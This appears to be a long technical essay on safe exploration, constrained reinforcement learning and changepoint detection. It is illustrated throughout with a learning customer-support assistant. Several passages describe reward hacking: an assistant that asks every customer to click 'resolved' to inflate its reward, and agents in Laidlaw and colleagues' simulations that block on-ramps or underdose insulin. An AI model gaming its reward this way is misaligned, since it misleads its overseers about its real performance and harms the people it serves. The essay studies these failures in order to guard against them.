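SafeOpt and TVSafeOpt choose one option at a time, and their choices don't restrict later ones. But a robot's position determines where it can go next, so it may get stuck in a place that is itself safe. Sui and colleagues mention earlier work by Moldovan and Abbeel that requires an agent to be able to recover from every state it visits, but a policy that guarantees this doesn't always exist.

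*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) presents an algorithm for exploring when the safety of states changes over time. An agent can't count on retreating to a state that was safe a moment ago, as it could if safety were fixed, because that state may no longer be safe when the agent arrives. The algorithm therefore lets the agent enter a state only if that state is safe now, reachable from the previous safe set, and one step from a state that should still be safe at the next step. It predicts safety with a Gaussian process over space and time, and subtracts a margin for the fastest possible change.

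Wachi and colleagues ran 100 simulations on a grid of 400 squares. Their algorithm never failed, while a version that ignored time failed in 36 of them. Their algorithm was cautious and identified only 43% of the safe squares, though the version that ignored time identified just 28%.

Wachi and colleagues also simulated a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, which had to stay in the light. Their algorithm took no unsafe actions, while the version that ignored time took 17. The light data came from five real images, and linear interpolation filled in the steps between them, which made the changes smooth, as the method requires. The method assumes that hazards don't appear suddenly between one step and the next, so its guarantee would not cover the new refund scam.

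### Limits that hold only in the long run

The methods so far try to respect the limit at every step. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such limits hard constraints and contrasts them with expected constraints, which bound the total cost on average. The standard model for expected constraints is the constrained Markov decision process. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, let its rewards, constraints and dynamics all change between episodes. In episode m, the agent has to

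maximise V_r subject to V_g ≥ b_m

where V_r is the expected total reward, V_g is the expected total of a separate safety signal, and b_m is the required minimum.

Their algorithm combines the two goals into V_r + μ(V_g − b_m), where μ is a penalty for falling short of the minimum. After each episode it makes two updates. The primal update changes the policy:

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(α(Q_r + μQ_g))

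Here Q_r and Q_g are the estimated future reward and safety after that action, and α is the step size. The dual update changes the penalty, which in its simplest form is

μ ← max(0, μ + η(b_m − V_g))

For refunds, the shortfall b_m − V_g is the loss per chat minus $0.50. With η = 2, a loss of $0.60 per chat raises μ by 0.2 per update, so μ goes from 0 to 1 in five updates. As μ grows, the policy moves away from actions that lead to losses.

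This process corrects violations after they happen. SafeOpt uses a lower bound on safety, so it avoids an option until there is evidence that it is safe. Ding and Lavaei instead use optimistic estimates of both reward and safety, which encourage the agent to try unfamiliar actions and find out whether they are unsafe.

To cope with change, the algorithm estimates V_g and the other values from recent episodes only, and it periodically resets the policy to choose all actions with equal probability. The reset schedule depends on a variation budget, B, which is an upper limit on the total change in the rewards, constraints, dynamics and best policy. Ding and Lavaei assume that the agent knows B in advance. They also require either a separate budget for the constraint in each period between resets, or a known amount by which some policy can always exceed the minimum.

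With that known slack and finitely many states and actions, the total violation over M episodes is at most of order M^(2/3) B^(1/3), ignoring other factors, so the average per episode is at most of order (B/M)^(1/3). If the world changes by a fixed total amount, running 1,000 times as many episodes cuts the bound on the average to a tenth, but if it keeps changing at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to M and the bound never falls. A company that doesn't know how much fraud will change next year can't choose B with confidence.

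The bound has another limitation, because Ding and Lavaei measure violation as

max(0, Σ(b_m − V_g))

so safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. If the company lost $0.10 per chat on half its days and $0.90 on the others, the average would be exactly $0.50 and the long-run violation would be zero. Yet half the days would exceed the limit by $0.40. Ding and Lavaei justify their measure with examples such as energy supply, where what matters is the balance between supply and demand over time. The company might accept it for refunds, but it can't make up for leaking one customer's data by protecting everyone else's.

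A stricter measure, positive violation, counts only the shortfalls. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) describes an earlier bandit algorithm whose regret and positive violation both grow roughly as √T + C, where T is the number of rounds and C measures how much the rewards and constraints change. The paper studies whether an algorithm can do better when only the changes in the constraints matter.

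*Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) cites a 2009 result that no algorithm can keep both regret and total violation growing more slowly than the number of rounds if rewards and costs can both change arbitrarily. The agent doesn't know whether later rounds will let it make up for a violation now. Guarantees on both therefore depend on limiting how rewards or costs can change. For example, *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) aims for zero violations when constraints change slowly.

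### Replacing a policy only when the forecast is better

A company may care less about an absolute limit than about not making its service worse. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, define safety in this way. They compare each new policy with a baseline policy, such as a doctor's original prescription, and require

P(future performance of new policy ≥ future performance of baseline) ≥ 1 − α

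Suppose a new version of the assistant would have solved 78%, 76%, 74% and 72% of problems in the last four months, while the baseline solved 71% each month. The new version's average is 75%, so a test that ignored time would favour it. But if the trend continues, it will solve only 70% next month.

The algorithm, called SPIN, takes such trends into account:

1. Split the past data into two parts, one for finding a new policy and one for testing it.
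2. Estimate how the new policy would have performed in each past episode. SPIN does this by importance sampling, which gives more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did.
3. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it to a future episode.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for the forecast. SPIN randomly flips the signs of the errors around the curve, refits it many times, and sees how much the forecast varies.
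5. Do the same for the baseline. Deploy the new policy only if its lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound, and otherwise keep the baseline.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender whose users' interests changed with the seasons. They compared it with a similar algorithm that assumed nothing would change. A violation means the algorithm chose a policy worse than the baseline, and the target was a violation rate of at most 5%.

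| Speed of change | SPIN, violations | SPIN, improvement | No change assumed, violations | No change assumed, improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.62 | 0% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.28 | 19.8% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 0.21 | 15.3% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.18 | 11.9% | 0.07 |

The algorithm that assumed no change did worst when change was slow. Slow change made its estimates wrong without making them much noisier, while faster change made them so noisy that the algorithm rarely replaced the baseline. SPIN exceeded its target slightly at higher speeds. Its intervals are exact only with unlimited data, and it reuses old test data to narrow them, so successive tests aren't fully independent. Without any safety test, 38% to 40% of choices were violations whenever the world was changing.

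SPIN assumes that performance changes smoothly, so it can't guarantee safety after a sudden scam or redesign. It also assumes that the agent's own actions don't cause the change, so it doesn't cover an assistant that teaches customers to click out of habit. Finally, the old policy must have tried every action with some minimum probability. If the assistant handed over one chat in 1,000 and a new policy would hand over half of them, each past handover would count 500 times, and a few unusual chats could determine the forecast.

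SPIN compares policies by their reward. If the reward is clicks, it could deploy, with high confidence, an assistant that asks every customer to press "resolved", even when these assumptions hold. The company should run the test on audited outcomes instead, although it will then have far less data and approve fewer updates.

### Changes outside the safe set

Detectors need data on actions that the agent rarely takes, but safety rules may forbid those actions. DARLING chooses every action at random in some episodes. If the assistant picked its refund limit at random between $40 and $500, 85% of its choices would be above the $110 the audit certified. The resets in Ding and Lavaei's algorithm raise the same problem, and so does SPIN's requirement that the old policy try everything.

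SafeOpt and TVSafeOpt avoid this danger by staying inside the safe set, but they may miss changes outside it. Suppose a new identity check makes $300 refunds safe. If nothing changes at the limits the assistant is allowed to use, the change is dormant, and the assistant can't detect it from its own data.

The smoothness assumption provides a little information about nearby options. If each extra dollar changes the margin by at most half a cent, the margin at $120 must be within $0.05 of the margin at $110. But the margin at $300 could differ by up to $0.95, so the assumption is almost no help in judging whether that limit is safe. If the company misses an improvement, it solves fewer problems than it could but isn't endangered. Missing a deterioration is more serious if the company expects to use the option in an emergency and nobody has tested it recently.

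One way around the conflict is to review the assistant's exploratory decisions before they take effect. The assistant could propose refunds of up to $300 in a random sample of chats, with an employee checking each one before the company pays. The company would learn how many proposals were wrongful without paying those refunds. However, this wouldn't show how fraudsters would behave if they knew that nobody checked. The company could test that only by paying some refunds without a check, on a small enough scale that it could afford the losses.

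### When the safety signal changes meaning

All these guarantees concern the quantity that the algorithm measures. TVSafeOpt, for instance, assumes that each measurement equals the true margin plus random noise that averages to zero. If the measurements become biased, the algorithm can make every calculation correctly and still certify options that are no longer safe.

Suppose the company replaces its refund audits with a fraud filter that checks every refund after payment. At first, 50 of the 500 daily refunds are wrongful, and the filter flags 40 of them. For simplicity, it never flags a legitimate refund. The company knows the filter catches 80% of wrongful refunds, so it divides the flagged losses of $0.16 per chat by 0.8 and correctly estimates the total loss at $0.20 per chat.

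Fraudsters then learn to avoid the filter. There are now 160 wrongful refunds a day, but the filter still flags only 40.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All refunds | 500 | 610 |
| Flagged refunds | 40 | 40 |
| Wrongful refunds without a flag | 10 of 460 (2.2%) | 120 of 570 (21.1%) |
| Estimated loss per chat | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| True loss per chat | $0.20 | $0.64 |

This is a meaning shift in the safety signal, because a refund without a flag is now much more likely to be wrongful. The company believes it has a margin of $0.30, but it is $0.14 over the limit. The limit on drift doesn't help if the company estimated it from past flags, since it then describes how fast flagged losses change. The total number of refunds has risen, but a busy week could explain that.

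*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* describes how a shift can break the learned relationship between states, actions and constraint signals, and proposes generating new constraints from a predicted context. But if the company trained such a predictor on the filter's flags, the predictor would learn the filter's mistakes.

The company therefore has to audit its safety signal as well as its reward, including refunds the filter didn't flag. Auditing only flagged refunds would never reveal the change, because every flag is still correct. If the company audits 20 unflagged refunds a day, a CUSUM designed for this change would detect it after about 30 audits, or a day and a half.

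Audits can also make the certificate more reliable before anything goes wrong. Suppose the company checks 100 unflagged refunds and finds two wrongful ones. With 95% confidence, at most 6.2% of unflagged refunds are wrongful, which could add $0.11 to losses per chat. Together with the flagged $0.16, losses could reach $0.27, so the company can certify a margin of only $0.23. At a drift of $0.02 a day, that certificate lasts 11 days instead of 15.

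## Limiting the damage before an alarm

Every detector needs time to recognise a change, and until it does, the assistant keeps learning from a misleading signal. The company can estimate beforehand how much harm that will do:

expected harm ≈ extra harm per day × days until the company stops it + harm from what the agent learns in the meantime

After the redesign, 1,500 unsolved chats a day get a click, up from 300. The CUSUM takes 2.3 days on average to detect this, so the first term is 1,200 × 2.3, or 2,760 wrongly credited chats. The assistant wouldn't have solved these problems before the redesign either, but the company now counts the chats as successes and may not follow them up. The harm continues until the company acts. OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o, and the same delay here would add another 1,200 chats.

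The company should also allow for slower detection than average. About one time in 20, the CUSUM would take roughly twice its average number of audits to raise an alarm, which would double the first term to about 5,500 chats.

The second term depends on how quickly the assistant can change. Total variation distance measures the difference between an old policy p and a new policy q:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

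The sum covers every possible reply a. If the assistant explained the steps in 60% of chats and sent a link in 40%, and an update changes these shares to 61% and 39%, the distance is ½ × (0.01 + 0.01), or 1%, which amounts to changing one reply in 100.

Suppose each nightly update may change at most 1% of replies. A delay of 2.3 days includes at most three updates, so at most 3% of replies can change. Even if every changed reply would have solved the problem and now doesn't, learning lowers the solve rate by at most 3 points, from 70% to 67%. If the redesign comes just before an update, the company loses at most 100 solved problems on the first day, 200 on the second and 90 in the last 0.3 days, or 390 in total.

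This limit holds whatever a click means, because it applies to any yes-or-no outcome. But it doesn't limit how severe each failure can be. One reply in 100 amounts to 100 chats a day, and the assistant could expose a customer's data in any of them. High-stakes actions such as refunds still need safety certificates that expire.

The company can reduce the harm by auditing more or updating the assistant more slowly. The last column shows how long the assistant would take to make an improvement that changes 20% of its replies.

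| Audits a day | Limit on updates | Average delay | Wrongly credited chats | Largest fall in solve rate | Time to change 20% of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% a night | 2.3 days | 2,760 | 3 points | 20 days |
| 40 | 1% a night | 1.2 days | 1,380 | 2 points | 20 days |
| 100 | 1% a night | 0.5 days | 550 | 1 point | 20 days |
| 20 | 0.25% a night | 2.3 days | 2,760 | 0.75 points | 80 days |
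| 20 | 1% a week | 2.3 days | 2,760 | 1 point | 20 weeks |

Auditing more reduces both kinds of harm, but if each audit takes 15 minutes, going from 20 to 100 audits a day adds 20 hours of work daily. Slower updates need no extra staff, but they delay every improvement and don't reduce the number of wrongly credited chats.

### Capping the distance from a baseline

A small change can do more harm than a large one because it can take longer to detect. If the redesign had only doubled the clicks on unsolved problems, from 300 to 600 a day, a CUSUM designed for that change would take about 25 days to detect it. By then the company would have wrongly credited about 7,400 extra chats, and 25 nightly updates could have changed a quarter of the assistant's replies.

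The company therefore also needs a cap on the total distance from a fixed baseline policy. With a 5% cap, learning can't lower the solve rate by more than 5 points, however long the delay. But improvement stops at the cap until the company checks the current version and makes it the new baseline. That check is slow, because distinguishing a solve rate of 67% from one of 70% takes about 2,960 audits of each version, or almost ten months at 20 audits a day in total.

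Limits on policy updates are already common in reinforcement learning. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) derives a guarantee of improvement from total variation distance, then uses a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence in practice. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that such a limit bounds the worst-case decline in performance at each update. But performance there means expected reward, so the guarantee doesn't ensure better behavior if the reward is wrong.

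Limiting each reply separately may not be enough when a chat has several messages. If 1% of replies change and a chat has five, up to 4.9% of chats contain a changed reply, and one changed reply can alter the rest of the conversation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes an agent that doses simulated diabetes patients. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so it learns to give slightly less each time. Its doses stay close to the baseline's, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

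Laidlaw and colleagues recommend limiting changes in a policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it encounters each combination of state and action, rather than penalizing changes in its actions alone. They prove that for every penalty in a broad class of action-only penalties, there is a multi-step task in which an agent scores well after the penalty but does worse than the baseline on the true objective.

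### What a correlated signal guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much the target must improve when the signal does. In terms of the target Y and the signal R, their theorem is

(gain in Y) / σ_Y ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in R) / σ_R − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

A gain is the new policy's average minus the baseline's. The standard deviations σ_Y and σ_R and the correlation r between target and signal all describe the baseline policy's behaviour. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved:

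χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base

Here μ is the occupancy measure, and the sum is over all state-action pairs. If the baseline uses two replies equally often and the new policy uses them 55% and 45% of the time, χ² is 0.01. If the new policy instead raises handovers from 0.1% to 5.1%, the total variation distance is the same 5%, but χ² is 2.5. The theorem doesn't apply if the new policy does something the baseline never did.

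The proof is short:

1. Rescale target and signal so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline. Call them Z_Y and Z_R.
2. Under the baseline, Z_R − r·Z_Y then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r².
3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, switching to the new policy can raise the mean of this difference by at most √((1 − r²) χ²).
4. The new average of Z_R therefore exceeds r times the new average of Z_Y by at most that amount. Rearranging gives the theorem.

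The support company can calculate r from its audits if it counts each chat's outcome as part of the state. Before the redesign, the correlation between clicks and solved problems is 0.77. Suppose a new version of the assistant raises the click rate from 66% to 70%, with a χ² of 0.01. According to the theorem, the solve rate must have risen by at least 1.25 points.

After the redesign, the true correlation is 0.22. The same four-point rise in clicks now guarantees only that the solve rate hasn't fallen by more than 2.7 points. A company that still used 0.77 would deploy the new version, believing that improvement was guaranteed.

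The theorem accounts for reward hacking as the agent moves away from the baseline. But it assumes that the correlation under the baseline policy still matches what the company measured, and the redesign changes that correlation even if the assistant never learns anything.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on χ² in several simulations. In traffic control, for example, the agent's reward was average speed. Without a penalty, it learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. The table shows scores on the true objective, where higher is better.

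| Task | Baseline | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

The occupancy penalty did best in all four tasks, but these results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers found using the true objective. A company that could measure the true objective that easily wouldn't need the penalty.

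### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

The company could instead consider every target that is consistent with its evidence and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do this for all targets with a given correlation r. If g is the gain in the signal divided by σ_R, the worst case is

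(gain in Y) / σ_Y ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

In the support example, this tighter bound guarantees a gain of 1.4 points before the redesign and a loss of at most 1.5 points afterwards. But it still requires r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They picked values from 0.3 to 0.9 for different tasks. A company that suspects a change could assume a low r, but it would then reject many good updates.

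There is no limit to how bad the worst case can be in situations the baseline never reaches, because nothing is known about the target there. Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case scores than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, but the scores exclude runs that reached such situations. Liu and colleagues also tested an ensemble of reward models on a chatbot task, and it improved only slightly on the baseline.

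Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use pessimism without assuming a correlation. They treat the reward a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. The probability that the true objective has feature weights w is

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the written reward. φ describes the average behaviour that the written reward produces in the designer's environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adjusts for how well other rewards would have done.

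In one experiment, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but the robot is later used on a map that is 5% lava. The designer's map had no lava, so a reward that punished lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignored it. The robot samples several plausible objectives and chooses the path whose lowest score under any of them is highest, so it avoids the lava. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive through it.

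The support company could apply the same idea with two candidate objectives, the click rate and the share of chats that customers don't reopen within a week. If the assistant asks every customer to press "resolved", the click rate rises by 15.5 points but the share not reopened stays the same, so the worst-case gain is zero. If better answers raise the solve rate by 2 points, the click rate rises by 1.6 points and the share not reopened by 0.7, so the worst-case gain is 0.7 points. A pessimistic assistant would therefore choose to give better answers. The company has to compare gains over a baseline. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show, the choice can depend on where each scale has its zero.

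Pessimism makes a robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. It also fails if none of the candidate objectives is close to the true one. Inverse reward design relies most on the written reward in familiar situations, which is where the redesign changes what a click means. Reopened tickets help only if the redesign hasn't changed their meaning too.

### Conservative bandits

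Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They require that, after every round,

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × total reward the baseline would have earned

with α = 0.1 in this case. The difference between the two sides is a budget for experiments. In each round, the algorithm:

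1. finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound on its reward
2. calculates a lower bound on the budget that would remain after taking it
3. takes the action if this lower bound is at least zero, and otherwise takes the baseline action, which adds to the budget.

If the support assistant's baseline reply gets a click 66% of the time, each use adds 0.066 clicks to the budget. Trying a reply that gets no clicks subtracts 0.594, so it takes nine baseline replies to offset one such trial.

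Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the method to decisions that depend on context. They prove that the total loss from being cautious stays below a fixed amount, however long the algorithm runs. That amount can be large, though. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that the algorithm often uses the baseline for a very long time before it explores. A company that can tolerate some early losses could use the rule in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026), which adds a fixed reserve to the budget.

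The rule also lets past success offset a later disaster. If the assistant gets clicks in 70% of chats for 100 days, it builds up a surplus of 106,000 clicks over what the rule requires. It could then get no clicks for almost 18 days without breaking the rule. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) prevents this by applying the limit to the expected reward in every round, which also protects each individual patient in a medical trial.

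In tasks with several steps, the baseline can't always repair the damage. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that exploration may leave the agent in a state from which even the baseline performs poorly. For example, switching back to the baseline halfway through a chat won't necessarily win over a customer who is already angry.

All these rules measure harm in terms of reward. Before the redesign, a click rate of at least 59.4% means the assistant solves at least 62% of problems. Afterwards, half of the customers with unsolved problems click anyway, so the assistant could meet the same limit by solving only 41% of problems. The algorithm would keep adding to its budget while the service got worse.

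*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* also covers a constraint on a quantity other than the reward. The company could therefore let the assistant learn from clicks but apply the limit to audited outcomes. With only 20 audits a day, the assistant would have to use the baseline much more often.

### Keeping traffic on a frozen policy

A simpler way to limit losses to 10% is to let the learning assistant handle only 10% of chats and leave the rest to a frozen version. If the frozen version solves 70% of problems, the company solves at least 63% overall, even if the learning assistant solves none. This guarantee doesn't depend on clicks, so the redesign doesn't affect it, but it assumes that the frozen version keeps working.

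Wu and colleagues describe testing on a small share of traffic as standard practice at internet companies, but note that finding the best option this way can take too long. The learning assistant gets only a tenth of the data, and only a tenth of customers benefit from its improvements.

The company could later reverse the shares and keep 10% of chats on the frozen version. This split would no longer limit losses much, but it would let the company keep measuring the correlation in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, which must be measured on the baseline's own behaviour. Auditing 200 of these chats would be more than enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.77 from one of 0.22.

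### Falling back on a lower bound

The company can also return all chats to the frozen version whenever a lower bound on the learning assistant's performance drops below a set limit. This is stricter than waiting for an alarm, because the company acts as soon as it can no longer show that the assistant is good enough. Like SPIN, *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a lower bound before deployment to decide whether a new driving policy should replace the current one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a method that instead mixes the current and new policies in steps of 10% and selects the mixture with the highest lower bound.

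The limit must allow for sampling error. Suppose the assistant solves 70% of problems and the company checks the last 200 audits. The 95% lower bound is typically about 65%, so a limit of 65% would trigger a fallback in more than half of all checks with nothing wrong. A limit of 60% would trigger one in about 9% of checks. The company could use 1,000 audits for a tighter bound, but at 20 a day these would cover 50 days, and the older ones would hide a recent fall in the solve rate.

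A fallback rule based on clicks would have far more data, but like any floor on the click rate, it would miss the redesign. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) calculates bounds for a new policy from logged rewards, and those bounds would also miss the redesign if the rewards were clicks.

The frozen version needs regular audits as well. If the company introduced new prices after freezing it, the frozen version would give customers the old ones, and falling back to it could do more harm than the original fault.

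## Finding the cause of an alarm and updating the objective

When the CUSUM raises an alarm, the company knows that more clicks than usual seem to come from unsolved chats, but not why. A wrong guess about the cause can be expensive. If the company goes back to an older assistant when the real cause is a new chat window, customers lose months of improvements and the clicks remain misleading. The company should therefore:

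1. stop the assistant from learning
2. confirm the change on fresh audits
3. estimate when the change began
4. find the cause
5. choose a remedy and decide which data to keep
6. let learning resume in stages.

### Confirming the alarm

While learning is on hold, the company should keep recording clicks and audits, because it needs them to find the cause. If an agent adapts by rereading its past rewards, the company has to both freeze its parameters and stop adding to the rewards it rereads. The hold delays improvements but keeps the assistant's behaviour constant during the investigation.

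The company can't confirm the alarm with the audits that triggered it, because a CUSUM stops when recent results look unusually bad. It can instead audit 40 new clicked chats and treat the change as real if at least six are unsolved. That happens 0.9% of the time if nothing has changed and 92% of the time after the redesign. It happens only 15% of the time if the unsolved share has doubled, so confirming a smaller change takes a larger sample.

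### Estimating when the change began

The CUSUM gives a rough date for the change without extra work, because the evidence behind an alarm starts just after the score was last at zero. To know how far off this date could be, the company needs a confidence set, which is a set of dates that contains the true one with a stated probability.

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct such a set after an alarm from any detector. They test every possible date t separately. If the change happened at t, the results before t should fit the old distribution, f₀, and the results from t onwards should fit the new one, f₁. When the company knows both distributions, it can calculate two quantities:

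- evidence that t is too early: the largest product of f₀/f₁ over results from t onwards
- evidence that t is too late: the largest product of f₁/f₀ over results going back from t − 1.

The method drops a candidate date t if either product exceeds 1/(αr), where r is the chance that the detector would still be running at t if nothing had changed. The remaining dates include the true one with probability at least 1 − 2α, provided the alarm came after a real change.

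Suppose the redesign happened just after audit 1,000. With α at 5% and r close to 1, either product has to reach about 20 (3.0 nats) to rule out a date. Evidence against a date grows by an average of 0.129 nats per audit if the date is too early and 0.2025 if it is too late. The company can therefore typically rule out dates more than 23 audits before the change or more than 15 after it. That leaves a range of just under two days, or about 19,000 chats. A company that releases five updates a week would usually find one or two in that range, so timing alone is weak evidence about the cause.

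The guarantee doesn't cover false alarms. Saha and Ramdas prove that it can't if the detector has a finite average run length and the set contains only dates up to the alarm. After a false alarm, no change has happened yet, so every date in the set is wrong. This is a good reason to confirm the alarm before dating the change.

*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, June 2026) removed the need to know the distribution before or after the change. The method scores each result and ranks it among all the scores since a candidate date t. If t is the true date of the change, every rank is equally likely. If the change came later, old and new results are mixed and the ranks become predictable, so a winning bet on them is evidence that t is too early. To rule out dates that are too late, the method bets on ranks computed backwards in time.

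In a test on handwritten digits, the images changed from threes to sevens at observation 400, and the 90% confidence set for the change point ran from 395 to 400. With an 80/20 mix of the two digits before the change and a 20/80 mix after it, the set ran from 396 to 407. Another test simulated a winery switching its bottling line from white wine to red at bottle 400. The 90% set began at bottle 387, so the winery could release the first 386 as white.

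Data from before the earliest plausible date in the range are probably free of the change, and data from after the latest probably reflect the new conditions. But the method assumes that the order of results within each period doesn't matter, which is false if the assistant's request for clicks spreads from 1% to 90% of chats over several weeks. In that case there is no single date of change, and the company should set aside the data from the whole transition.

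### Separating the possible causes

Interface and pipeline faults are usually the quickest causes to check. The company can run saved cases through the old and new versions of the pipeline and compare the rewards. If the same chat gets a different reward, the pipeline is at fault. To test the interface, the company can show the old chat window to a random group of customers, since it can't replay their clicks. If clicks keep their old meaning only in that group, the redesign is the cause.

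To test for a change in the user population, the company should compare audits within each group of users. Suppose the unsolved share of clicked chats has risen from 5% to 10%. If the share is still 5% in the old market but 25% in a new market that supplies a quarter of the clicks, the new market explains the whole increase. The company should define groups by facts fixed before the chat, such as country or age of account. Chat length would be a poor choice because a change in the assistant could alter it.

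Stricter reviewers can cause an alarm even if neither the assistant nor the clicks have changed. If they began to reject 19% of the solutions they used to accept, the unsolved share of clicked chats would rise to 22.7%, the same share as after the redesign. The company can distinguish the two causes by looking at the unclicked chats. The share that reviewers mark as solved rises from 21% to 56% after the redesign, but falls to 17% if reviewers become stricter. To confirm that reviewers have become stricter, the company can have them review the anchor set again and check whether they reject chats they once accepted. To check whether customers' standards have changed, it can ask a random sample of customers to rate a fixed set of replies and compare the ratings with earlier ones.

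None of these tests reveals a changed target, so the company has to ask customers what they needed and whether they got it, without using the auditors' checklist. If customers reject outcomes that auditors accept, such as an explanation of how to change a delivery address, the checklist is out of date.

Finally, the company can compare the current assistant with the frozen version. It should randomly assign customers rather than individual chats, so that each customer deals with only one version. If clicks have lost their meaning only with the current assistant, its behaviour is the likely cause.

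| Cause | Test | Result if this is the cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface or pipeline | Replay saved cases; show some customers the old window | Rewards differ for the same case, or the old window restores the click's meaning | Repair the fault and correct or discard the affected rewards |
| User population | Compare audits within groups | The meaning is steady in each group, but the mix has changed | Estimate the click's meaning separately for each group |
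| Rating standards | Repeat the anchor set; ask customers to rate fixed replies | The same cases get different ratings | Restore the old guideline or recalibrate |
| Target | Ask customers what they needed | Customers reject outcomes that auditors accept | Rewrite the objective and the checklist |
| Agent's behaviour | Compare with the frozen version | Only the current version has the problem | Go back to the frozen version and fix the reward |

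The cause remains ambiguous if clicks have lost the same amount of meaning with both versions, in every group and under both window designs, while reviewers' ratings and customers' needs are steady. Customers may have changed their clicking habits for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Or they may have learned to click automatically after months of requests, and now do so with the frozen version too. If the company had assigned chats rather than customers at random, regular customers would have used both versions. New customers haven't learned this habit, but they may differ from regular customers in other ways.

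The company has to recalibrate the click in either case, but it needs to change the assistant only if the second explanation is right. Removing the request has little downside, so the company could do both and assign customers properly from then on.

### How far back the data remain usable

The cause of the alarm determines which data the company should keep. If the company restores the old chat window, the data from before the redesign are good again, and it should discard the recent clicks. If customers want something new, the recent data are good and the old data may mislead the assistant.

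*Testing stationarity and change point detection in reinforcement learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether old data still lead to the right decisions when an agent's actions affect what happens later. The test examines the optimal Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the total future reward expected after action a in situation s if the agent then acts as well as possible. The best policy always picks the action with the highest Q. A change in how often situations occur doesn't alter this function, so the test doesn't flag such changes when they don't affect decisions.

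The preprint, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), describes how the test works on data from time T₀ to T:

1. Choose a possible change point u, leaving out dates near either end, where one side would have too little data.
2. Estimate the optimal Q-function separately from the data before u and after u.
3. Average the absolute difference between the two estimates over all the situations and actions in the data, and multiply it by √((u − T₀)(T − u)) / (T − T₀). The multiplier reduces the influence of dates near the ends.
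4. Repeat for every u and take the largest result.
5. Simulate how large that result would be from estimation noise alone. Reject the hypothesis of no change if the real result would be rare, for example if noise would match it less than 5% of the time.

To choose training data, Li and colleagues start with a short window of recent data and lengthen it step by step until the test detects a change. They then train on the longest window in which the test detected no change. If it never detects a change, they use all the data.

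Li and colleagues applied the method to the 2018 Intern Health Study, which followed first-year doctors in the United States for 26 weeks. Each week, each doctor had a 25% chance that an app would send them suggestions for being more active. The reward was the doctor's average daily step count. The researchers used the first 22 weeks of data to learn policies for when to send suggestions, and the last four to estimate how well each policy would do.

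| Specialty | Doctors | Data the method chose | Steps a day, chosen data | Steps a day, all 22 weeks | Steps a day, study's random messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | Last 6 weeks | 8,237 | 8,108 | 7,824 |
| Paediatrics | 211 | Last 5 weeks | 7,883 | 7,925 | 7,731 |
| Family practice | 125 | All 22 weeks | 8,063 | 8,063 | 7,968 |

Discarding old data added about 130 steps a day in emergency medicine but lost about 40 in paediatrics. With a different weight on future rewards, the gain was about 170 and the loss about 110. Li and colleagues think that paediatrics had two changes and that conditions after the second resembled those before the first, so the method discarded old data that were still relevant. These gains and losses are estimated from logged data, since no doctor used the new policies, and differences of 1% or 2% may be partly noise.

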